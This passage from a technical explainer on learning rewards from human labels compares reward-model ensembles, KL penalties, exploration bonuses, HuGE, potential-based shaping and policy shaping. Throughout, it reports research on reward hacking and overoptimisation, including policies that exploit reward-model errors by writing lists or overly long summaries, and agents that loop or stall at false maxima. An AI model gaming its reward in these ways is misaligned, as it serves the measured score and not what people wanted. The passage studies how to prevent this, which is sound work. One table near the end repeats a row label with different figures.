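|---|---|---|---|---|
| False maximum | 5, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Real progress | 2, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.89 |
| New state | 4, 0, 3, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The false maximum could be an open microwave that one model badly overrates. Its scores differ from their mean by 3, −1, −1, 0 and −1, so the variance is 12/5 = 2.4 and the penalty is 1.2. The scores for the real progress, perhaps a gripper on the cabinet handle, are nearly equal, so its penalty is only 0.01. The microwave's mean score is 0.1 points higher, so an agent that maximises the mean prefers it, but using the minimum or the variance penalty makes the agent prefer the handle.

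The new state could be a half-open cabinet door that no one has labelled. Its mean is as high as the false maximum's, but both conservative objectives score it far below the handle. If the agent has to pass through this state to finish the task, these objectives discourage it from doing so. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models disagree because one of them is wrong or because nobody has labelled anything similar.

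The median would do better in this example. It is 1 for the false maximum, 1.9 for the handle and 2 for the new state, so it excludes the one estimate that is far too high without penalising disagreement itself. It would fail if three of the five models overrated the microwave.

All of these except the mean require the models' scores to have a common zero point, which the labels don't determine. If one model's scores were all 10 points lower, the minimum would always be that model's score, and the other four models would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero.

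### Staying close to a starting policy

The engineer can also be cautious with a single reward model, by penalising the policy for moving away from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a trained policy $\pi$, it is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where the sum runs over everything the agent might do. It is zero if the policies are the same, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on behaviour that was rare at the start. The unit is the nat. A policy that always does what the starting policy did in one attempt out of ten is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, away. If the starting policy did it once in a thousand attempts, the distance is 6.9 nats.

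The agent then maximises the average learned reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The standard reason for the KL penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

Suppose a starting policy ends 89.9% of its attempts at the handle, 10% at the microwave and 0.1% at the half-open door. With the mean scores from the table and $\beta = 0.5$, always ending at the microwave is worth 2.0 − 0.5 · 2.3 = 0.85, compared with 1.85 for the handle and −1.45 for the half-open door. The penalty puts the microwave, the false maximum, below the handle without any ensemble, but only because the starting policy seldom ended there. It lowers the value of the half-open door even more for the same reason.

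The best policy under this objective is usually a mixture. It multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the agent ends at the handle in 88% of attempts, almost the same as before training, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it ends at the microwave in 99%. The switch happens at about $\beta = 0.045$, so whether a given $\beta$ is cautious depends on the size of the errors in the scores.

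Penalising distance from the starting policy works best for language models, which usually start from a decent policy. A robot arm that starts with random motion has no good behaviour to stay close to. If it starts by choosing among three actions with equal probability, any fixed choice incurs a penalty of $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats, per step. In the corridor, standing at position 3 incurs the same penalty per step as walking to the goal, so the penalty only makes the agent behave more randomly.

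Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far optimisation can go before it does harm. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward in their language-model experiments followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad\text{or}\quad R = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The first formula is for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The second is for reinforcement learning. They chose the first formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

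Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, best-of-n sampling has lost all its gains at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. KL divergence can't be compared directly between the two methods, however, because reinforcement learning used far more of it to achieve the same improvement.

Simple random error would not explain why the true reward falls. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, and the two were normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward would rise half as fast as the learned reward and never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different form or that something else is also going wrong.

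In one study, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. Runs with different penalty weights reached the same true reward at the same KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Some newer methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits those methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

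How far a policy can safely move depends on the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues did not manage to put into a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If $p$ is 1%, $K$ is about 4.1 nats with 3,000 comparisons and about 8.7 with 300,000. A hundred times as many labels therefore raises the maximum gain by only 45%. A policy whose KL divergence exceeds $K$ gains nothing more and risks overoptimisation.

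The same ceiling applies when the labels are noisy. In the experiments, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from labels supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted growth with the number of labels explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. But the proof covers labellers who make mistakes mostly on close pairs, and doesn't cover people who make the same mistake about an obvious pair.

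### What ensembles achieved with a quarter of the labels wrong

Coste and colleagues tested the ensemble objectives on language models in 2023. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human and provided the true reward. They generated answers to 46,000 prompts, reversed 25% of the resulting labels, and trained each of five small reward models on the full set. The five models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data.

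The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt (about 8.4 nats). With clean labels, the ensemble objectives improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With 25% of labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). With these noisy labels, optimising the plain mean led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

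The researchers also trained the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of true reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the true reward.

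Disagreement among the five models partly explains this. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximised the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. Without the penalty, PPO had apparently been moving towards answers that one or two models overrated, as in the microwave example.

All five models had learned from the same wrong labels. The ensemble probably helped because the errors were random and each model picked up different ones. Coste and colleagues collected all the labels before training, so their results don't show whether an ensemble helps as much when people keep labelling new behaviour.

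The engineer also has to choose how strong the variance penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble objectives from a single formula:

$$-\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

This equals the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the models' scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus a variance penalty with a weight of $1/(2\beta)$. A penalty weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to $\beta = 1$, where the formula gives 1.39 for the false maximum, 1.89 for real progress and 1.16 for the new state.

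The variance penalty had put the false maximum at 0.8, below the lowest of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of those scores can justify a value that low. The variance also treats a score that is far too high the same as one that is far too low, so the scores −1, 3, 3, 2 and 3 would get 0.8 too. Their formula reacts more strongly to a low score than to a high one, and gives this second set 0.51.

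Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty, because a small ensemble doesn't contain enough information for anything more detailed. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They suggest setting the penalty's weight to $1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. For a KL weight of 0.01 that would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 in a PPO run. Hahami and colleagues also allow the variance weight to be set separately from the KL weight, and they ran no training experiments that could show which value works better.

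### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. Suppose most people wrongly think that position 3 in the corridor is closer to the goal than position 4, and the five models score position 3 at 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.5 and 3.5. The variance is 0.004, so the penalty only lowers the score from 3.5 to 3.498, and the false maximum remains.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in reward models trained mostly on human labels. They built these from T5, a family of language models first trained on general text, a stage called pretraining. They ran the pretraining five times and trained each resulting model on the labels five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run.

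Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In one test, a language model summarised online posts, and the largest reward models tested picked the best of its summaries. A still larger reward model preferred the picked summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. The mean, the median and the more conservative objectives differed little. The minimum was generally worse than the others, though it was slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on the summaries.

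During reinforcement learning, ensembles made overoptimisation rarer but didn't eliminate it, and some problems developed even when the reward models were pretrained separately. A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the labelled data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All five reward models rewarded these patterns, so averaging their outputs didn't help.

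Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the examples they learned from but underestimate it further away. For example, every model in an ensemble may have learned that slightly longer summaries are better and extended the pattern to very long ones. The learned reward had the same kind of error for the robot that moved a spoon past a person's mouth to the back of the head. A second reward model trained on the same recordings would probably have made that mistake too.

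More recent work supports this explanation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of an average. If each of $J$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance to 0.6 of a single model's, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5. In tests on real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

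They also prove that you can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by 1 point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were 1 point better. Someone has to check the answers another way, such as with new human labels or a program that can verify them.

In a further test, five reward models chose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The full ensemble chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. No way of combining the scores was clearly better than taking the mean. On 120 test problems, the mean picked 12 correct answers, and the minimum and the variance penalty each picked 13. The language model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so a larger test might find a difference. This test did not show the large advantage that conservative objectives had over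 the mean in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments, where the errors were random and the search was much longer.

Ensembles are still the most common way to measure uncertainty in a reward model, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods. One alternative is to train a single model to predict both a score and how much that score is likely to vary. This captures the noise in people's answers, which is different from the uncertainty that comes from having few answers.

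### The theoretical case for pessimism

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that optimising a learned reward cautiously can succeed where optimising it directly would fail however many labels people give. Their method considers every reward function that fits the labels about as well as the best-fitting one. It scores each behaviour against a fixed reference behaviour under each of these functions, and picks the behaviour whose lowest score is highest.

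In the earlier example with four kitchen photos, the microwave is open in A and B, and the gripper is on the cabinet handle in A and D. The 999 comparisons of A with B establish that having the gripper on the handle is worth about 0.1 points, but the single comparison of B with C gives almost no information about how much an open microwave is worth.

With C as the reference, D differs only in the gripper, so every plausible reward function scores D slightly higher than C. A and B also differ from C in the microwave, and some plausible functions score an open microwave very low. The method therefore correctly picks D. The method's expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so a hundred times as many labels make it ten times smaller.

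The guarantee requires labels that determine the difference between the best behaviour and the reference, but not every other difference. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common behaviour in the data as the reference. In this example that would be B, which appears in all 1,000 comparisons. The only certain improvement on B is to put the gripper on the handle, as in A. D also differs from B in having the microwave shut, and one label can't rule out that this is worse. The method therefore picks A, which has a true score of −0.9.

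A stalled robot produces labels much like these. If it spends most of its time beside an open microwave, most of the clips people compare show an open microwave. The labels then provide a lot of information about small differences between those clips but very little about whether the robot should move on, so an agent that is pessimistic about uncertain rewards stays by the microwave.

With a neural network, nobody can list all the plausible reward functions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao regard a penalty for leaving the starting policy as a practical substitute, because it keeps the agent near behaviour that the labels cover. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a version that penalises an answer when its features inside the reward model are far from those of the starting model's answers. For a given distance, the penalty is larger in directions where the starting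 model's answers vary little.

When people can still add labels, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest the opposite approach of seeking out the comparisons that existing labels cover worst. In the kitchen example, that means asking more people about B and C.

### Rewarding disagreement instead of punishing it

An agent can seek out such uncertain states itself if disagreement earns a bonus. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, which gives the agent

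$$\bar r + w_t \cdot s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, the square root of a variance. The weight $w_t$ shrinks by a fixed percentage at every step, so the agent explores early and later concentrates on the mean. As people label the behaviour it finds, the models should come to agree and the bonus should shrink as well.

RUNE adds this bonus to PEBBLE and uses three reward models. Liang and colleagues tested it on simulated robot arm tasks, using labels from a program that was always correct. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

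| Task | Labels | PEBBLE alone | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlocking a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |

The bonus never lowered the average, but some of these gains could be due to a single run. PEBBLE's 80% on sweeping with 10,000 labels has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give. RUNE also had better learning curves than three exploration bonuses that don't use human labels, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

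The labels in these tests were clean, so disagreement came mostly from missing labels. Wrong labels also increase disagreement. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the five models disagreed much more from the start when 25% of labels were wrong. A bonus for disagreement could then draw the agent to behaviour that people find hard to judge, even after they have labelled it many times. Li and colleagues found that RUNE did fairly well on one running task with structured label noise, but they didn't measure whether the bonus was responsible.

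With a bonus weight of 0.5, the score of the half-open cabinet door in the five-model example rises from 2.0 to 2.7, while that of the gripper on the handle stays near 2.0. The false maximum at the microwave rises to 2.8, so the agent would go there first. This is useful if someone then labels what it does there and corrects the model that overrates it. If labelling has ended, the bonus only makes the false maximum more attractive until the weight has shrunk.

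### When caution frees an agent and when it traps one

Whether caution helps a stalled agent depends on where the models disagree. Suppose the scores in the corridor are means over five models. In the first case, the models disagree only about position 3, because one model scores it too high. In the second case, they agree about position 3 but disagree more and more beyond it, because the agent has rarely been there and people have labelled little of it. The variances at positions 4, 5 and 6 in this case are 1, 2 and 4. The table uses a weight of 0.5 for both the variance penalty and the bonus.

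| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Variance penalty, disagreement at position 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Variance penalty, disagreement beyond position 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Bonus, disagreement at position 3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Bonus, disagreement beyond position 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

When the disagreement is at position 3, the variance penalty can end the stall. At a discount factor of 0.5 and without the penalty, staying there is worth 7 and walking to the goal is worth 6.5. The penalty lowers the value of staying to 6, so walking becomes the better choice. The agent still has to discover this, because no position before the goal scores higher than position 3. A bonus would instead raise the value of staying to 8.

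When the disagreement lies beyond position 3, the penalty does serious harm. Under the mean scores, with a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal was the best behaviour, and better exploration could have found it. With the penalty, the goal scores 3.0 and position 3 scores 3.5, so staying at position 3 is best at any discount factor and better exploration no longer solves the problem.

The bonus helps in this case by raising the score at position 5 to 3.7, so an agent at position 3 finds a higher score after two random steps right instead of three. That happens about once in 900 tries instead of once in 27,000. If the bonus weight is above 1, position 4 outscores position 3 and the false maximum disappears. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can then keep going to the goal after the bonus has faded, because going to the goal is also the best behaviour under the mean scores. At a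 discount factor of 0.5 it isn't, so the agent would go back to stopping at position 3.

A penalty on KL divergence can also trap an agent if training restarts from a policy that has already stalled. Suppose this policy steps right only once in 200 times at positions 3, 4 and 5. Each deliberate step right then incurs a KL penalty of $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty weight of 1, walking to the goal earns 10.7 points more than staying before the penalty, but the penalty for the three steps is about 14.4 points. The engineer would have to start from an earlier policy or drop the penalty.

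Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit because it can only choose among attempts that the starting policy makes. If one attempt in 27,000 reaches the goal, even Coste and colleagues' 12,500 samples would have only a 37% chance of including a success.

This helps explain why caution has worked better for chatbots than the corridor example would suggest. An untrained robot has to go through unfamiliar states to reach the goal, and cautious optimisation lowers the reward for those states.

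Before choosing, an engineer can have the ensemble score the state where the agent has settled and some states closer to the goal, setting those up by hand if necessary. High disagreement where the agent has settled is a reason to use a penalty or collect more labels there, while high disagreement closer to the goal is a reason to use a bonus. If the models agree everywhere and the agent is still stuck, they may all share the same error, which only new labels or another outside check can reveal.

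## Using the labels only to steer exploration

Penalties and bonuses adjust doubtful scores, but the agent still trains to maximize the adjusted scores. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) does not use the scores as a reward. Torne and colleagues point out that a reward usually both determines which behaviour is best and guides the search for it, and HuGE separates these two jobs.

HuGE uses the labels only to guide exploration. The engineer defines success separately by giving the policy a goal state, such as the kitchen with all three doors open. The policy takes this goal as an input alongside the current state, so the same policy can head for position 4 or position 6, depending on the goal. Labelling mistakes can send the robot to explore in the wrong place, but they don't change the goal.

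### How HuGE works

Training repeats five steps:

1. People compare pairs of states that the robot has visited and pick the one closer to the goal. The system fits a score to their answers with the Bradley-Terry model. This fitted model is the goal selector.
2. The system draws one visited state at random, with higher-scoring states more likely. This state is the breadcrumb.
3. The robot starts from its usual starting state, and the policy steers it to the breadcrumb.
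4. From there, the robot takes random actions for a set number of steps, which can bring it to states it has never visited.
5. The system trains the policy on the recorded movements, without using the scores.

The labellers don't have to keep pace with the robot. In the experiments with people, the system prompted them for 20 labels after every 50 attempts. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, training continued.

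The draw in step 2 uses a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. If $f(s)$ is the score of state $s$, and a higher score means closer to the goal, the chance of drawing state $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{\alpha f(b)}}{\sum_s e^{\alpha f(s)}}$$

where the sum runs over all visited states. (Torne and colleagues write the score as a distance, so their formula has a minus sign.) The trust parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the draw follows the scores. Suppose the agent has visited positions 0 to 4 of the corridor, and the goal selector gives them the same scores as the learned reward did.

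| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance at $\alpha = 0$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance at $\alpha = 1$ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Chance at $\alpha = 5$ | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The agent should explore from position 4, because it lies past the false maximum at position 3. If each attempt ends with one random step, which goes right a third of the time, the agent can find position 5 only from position 4, and the goal only from position 5. If the policy always reaches its breadcrumb, finding the goal takes about 33 attempts on average at $\alpha = 0$, 25 at $\alpha = 1$ and 490 at $\alpha = 5$.

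Trusting the scores heavily slows the agent here because they are wrong just where it needs to move on. The HuGE agent still gets past the false maximum much more easily than one that follows the learned reward, which needed three correct random steps in a row. HuGE preserves the progress from each lucky step, because once the agent has visited position 5, it can go back there and explore further.

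Low trust looks good only because the corridor is so small. Suppose the agent has also visited 95 positions elsewhere, all with a score of 0. It then explores from position 4 in 1% of attempts at $\alpha = 0$, 8% at $\alpha = 1$, and still 0.7% at $\alpha = 5$. A high trust parameter therefore keeps the agent from searching irrelevant places but makes errors among the top-scoring states more harmful.

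### Learning from states the robot happened to reach

Step 5 uses hindsight relabelling, which treats a state that the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Suppose the breadcrumb was position 3, and the agent walked there from position 0 and then took a random step to position 4. The recording of these four moves gives ten examples, such as how to get from 3 to 4, from 2 to 4 and from 0 to 3. For each example, training raises the probability of the recorded action, given the state and the relabelled goal. An attempt of 100 steps, the length used in the kitchen, gives up to 5,050 examples.

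The policy gains nothing by waiting at position 3 when its goal is position 6, so it doesn't get stuck at the false maximum. It also gains nothing from the loops that trapped Knox and Stone's agents, and it no longer loses reward by finishing an attempt.

The relabelled examples are not always optimal, although Torne and colleagues call them that. An agent that goes from position 3 to 2, back to 3 and on to 4 also produces an example of stepping left at position 3 to reach position 4. Direct routes should outnumber such detours in the corridor, and the recordings should improve as the policy does. But this training only copies the actions that led to the goal, without testing whether another route would have been shorter.

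The policy can also stall for a reason unrelated to the labels. If the robot gets stuck on the way to a breadcrumb, the recording fills up with useless actions in one state, and a policy trained on them learns to get stuck there. HuGE therefore switches from the policy to random actions when the robot reaches the breadcrumb, runs out of time or stops making progress. When states are lists of positions, the system detects a lack of progress by measuring the distance between recent states. When they are camera images, it uses a classifier trained to recognise whether two images were taken only a few steps apart.

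Training from scratch can be too slow on a real robot, so Torne and colleagues sometimes begin with recorded demonstrations. The policy first learns to imitate them. The goal selector can learn from them too, because later states in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. A 50-step demonstration gives 1,275 comparisons without human labeling, though some will be wrong if the demonstrator took a detour.

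### Do wrong labels only slow learning?

Torne and colleagues write that if human feedback is incorrect or absent, exploration suffers but policy learning still converges to the optimal solution. The softmax supports this claim because it gives every visited state some chance of being the next breadcrumb. If the agent keeps exploring from all of these states, random actions should eventually take it to every state it can reach. But the argument depends on conditions that some tasks don't meet.

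HuGE requires the engineer to give the policy its goal, which is sometimes easy even when writing a reward function is hard. Torne and colleagues had a target picture when they taught a robot arm to draw the letter U, but no formula for how good a drawing was. A backflip is harder to specify because the robot lands in roughly the same position it started from, so no single state distinguishes a backflip from standing still. Christiano and colleagues could teach one because people compared clips of the whole movement. The labels in HuGE don't define the task, so they can't correct a badly chosen goal.

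The robot also has to be able to return to states it has visited. HuGE assumes that every attempt begins from the usual starting state, so someone or something has to close the cabinet between attempts. For the drawing task, a script used the robot arm to move the board's eraser. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) removes the need for separate resets by having the robot alternate between going to a goal and returning to the start, using the same policy for both. This requires changes the robot can undo, such as opening a cabinet door, so it would not work if the robot broke a plate.

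Random exploration also has to succeed within a reasonable time. In the drawing task, the robot had five possible actions and 12 steps, and every wrong stroke stayed on the board. Torne and colleagues say that only one sequence of actions gave the right drawing, so a robot choosing at random would find it about once in 244 million attempts. If the goal selector always picked the best partial drawing, and the policy could reproduce it, each further action would take about five tries, or 60 attempts for the whole letter. Without useful scores, the selector could instead pick any of the wrong drawings the robot had ever made. Torne and colleagues also made the task easier by starting from five demonstrations and having the robot take only a few random steps at a time.

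Uniform noise does limited damage to this kind of search. It shrinks the differences between scores, which makes the search less directed, much as lowering $\alpha$ would. Torne and colleagues also expect noisier labels to make exploration more uniform.

Consistent mistakes in the labels can make the search slower than having no labels at all. Suppose people misread the question, so that the score falls by one point with every step towards the goal. In a longer corridor with 20 visited positions and $\alpha = 1$, the system would choose the position nearest the goal about once in 280 million attempts. A uniform draw without labels would choose it once in 20. The agent would still converge in theory, but too slowly to be practical. An engineer could limit the damage by ignoring the scores in one attempt out of ten and drawing uniformly instead, which would select the nearest position about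 once in 200 attempts.

### Adding the scores to a correct reward

Another way to guide the search is to keep ordinary reinforcement learning and add the scores to a reward that is already correct, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Adding them directly would bring back the false maximum. Potential-based shaping instead pays the agent for changes in the score. The score is now called a potential, $\Phi$, and a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra

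$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition doesn't change which policy is best, however wrong the potential is. The extra rewards along a path cancel almost completely:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the attempt ends at a state with a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the attempt never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and the result is the same. The total extra reward therefore depends only on where the agent started.

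Take the corridor at a discount factor of 0.5, where the learned reward made it best to stop at position 3. Use the learned scores as the potential, but set it to 0 at position 6, where the agent gets the true reward of 1 and the attempt ends. Staying at position 3 now costs the agent 1.75 points on every step, which adds up to −3.5. Walking to the goal gives −2.25, then −1, then −3 plus the true reward:

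$$-2.25 + 0.5 \cdot (-1) + 0.25 \cdot (-3+1) = -3.25$$

Walking is better by 0.25, which is the value of the true reward from two steps further away. The false maximum is still in the potential, but it no longer affects the choice.

The cancellation also removes the reward for going in circles. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). In the corridor, the agent would lose 1 point by stepping from position 3 to 4 and regain it by stepping back.

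The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt can end, including at the time limit, which is easy to forget. Suppose an undiscounted agent starts at position 0 and runs out of time at position 3, where the system still uses the potential of 3.5. The agent has collected 3.5 points, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, so stopping short of the goal again earns more points than reaching it.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) have a small vision language model compare images in place of a person, and they fit the potential to its answers. Small models make more mistakes, but they argue that with shaping these mistakes only reduce how much learning speeds up, whereas with a learned reward they could make the final policy worse. They also fix the problem in the corridor example, where the step onto the goal earned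 −2. They pass the score through the logistic function and multiply it by 0.9, so the potential stays below the goal reward of 1 and the final step earns at least 0.1.

A wrong potential does no lasting harm because it acts like a bad first guess, which experience can correct. Many algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial Q-values instead.

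But the agent may take a very long time to get that experience. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the proof covers which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount and steer the agent away from useful states. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent at position 3 gets −0.35 for staying and −1.25 for stepping right. Staying looks better until the agent has reached the goal or learned that these differences cancel later. Shaping removes the stall in which the reward makes stopping the best choice, but the agent may still fail to explore past the false maximum.

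Extending the method can also easily break the guarantee. For example, dynamic potential-based advice takes an arbitrary reward for actions, such as good-or-bad labels, and learns a potential from it during training. Its inventors claimed the same guarantee, but according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, later work showed that the method can change which policy is best. Correcting this removed much of the method's practical benefit in the settings tested. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a replacement called PIES, which gradually reduces the extra reward so that none of it affects the final policy.

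Shaping needs a correct reward for finishing the task, so there must be a way to detect success. For opening a cabinet, a sensor on the door would be enough. Such a reward is a little more flexible than HuGE's goal state, because it can be given whenever the cabinet is open, wherever the arm is.

### Treating labels as evidence about actions

Good-or-bad labels on single actions suit a different method, policy shaping. It also assumes that the agent has a correct reward to learn from. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, don't turn the labels into rewards but treat each one as evidence about whether an action was right. They assume that a label is correct with probability $C$. If an action in a given state has $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the chance that it is a good action is

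$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

At $C = 0.7$, one "right" label gives 70%, two give 84% and three give 93%. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out, which gives 50%, the same as no labels. At $C = 0.5$, the labels have no effect.

The agent multiplies this number by the probability that its own experience gives the action, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose two people wrongly label moving right from position 3 as bad, and nobody has labelled the other two actions. The formula gives moving right a 16% chance of being good and leaves the others at 50%. A new agent with no preference would then move right 13% of the time instead of 33%. An agent that had found the goal and learned from its own experience to give moving right a probability of 99% would still do so 97% of the time.

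Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. The table compares the agent's total reward over 300 games with what it earned when learning without labels, as a share of the maximum possible. For comparison, they had the agent treat the labels as extra reward, without the cancellation that potential-based shaping provides.

| Labels | Pac-Man, policy shaping | Pac-Man, extra reward | Frogger, policy shaping | Frogger, extra reward |
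|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, all correct | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| On a tenth of actions, all correct | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| On a tenth of actions, all correct | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Policy shaping almost never did worse than learning without labels. Adding the labels as extra reward could trap the agent in endless loops when labels were rare or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near, and in Frogger the researchers had to make the extra reward very small to avoid the problem.

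In these tests, policy shaping used the true value of $C$, which an engineer would have to guess. When 80% of labels were correct but the agent assumed 55%, it learned about as slowly as without labels. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these two games, but it is risky because a single "wrong" label then rules out an action that has no other labels. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare.

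*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people and assumed $C = 0.7$. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games was 354 without labels, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with people. The simulated teacher knew only one way of winning and marked the others as wrong, while people approved of several. People gave no label about 30% of the time, and counting their silence as approval improved the results, probably in part because the recorded actions were already better than random ones. The agent always learned to win on these boards even without labels, so the experiment shows that labels can speed up learning, but not that they can get a stalled agent to start learning again.

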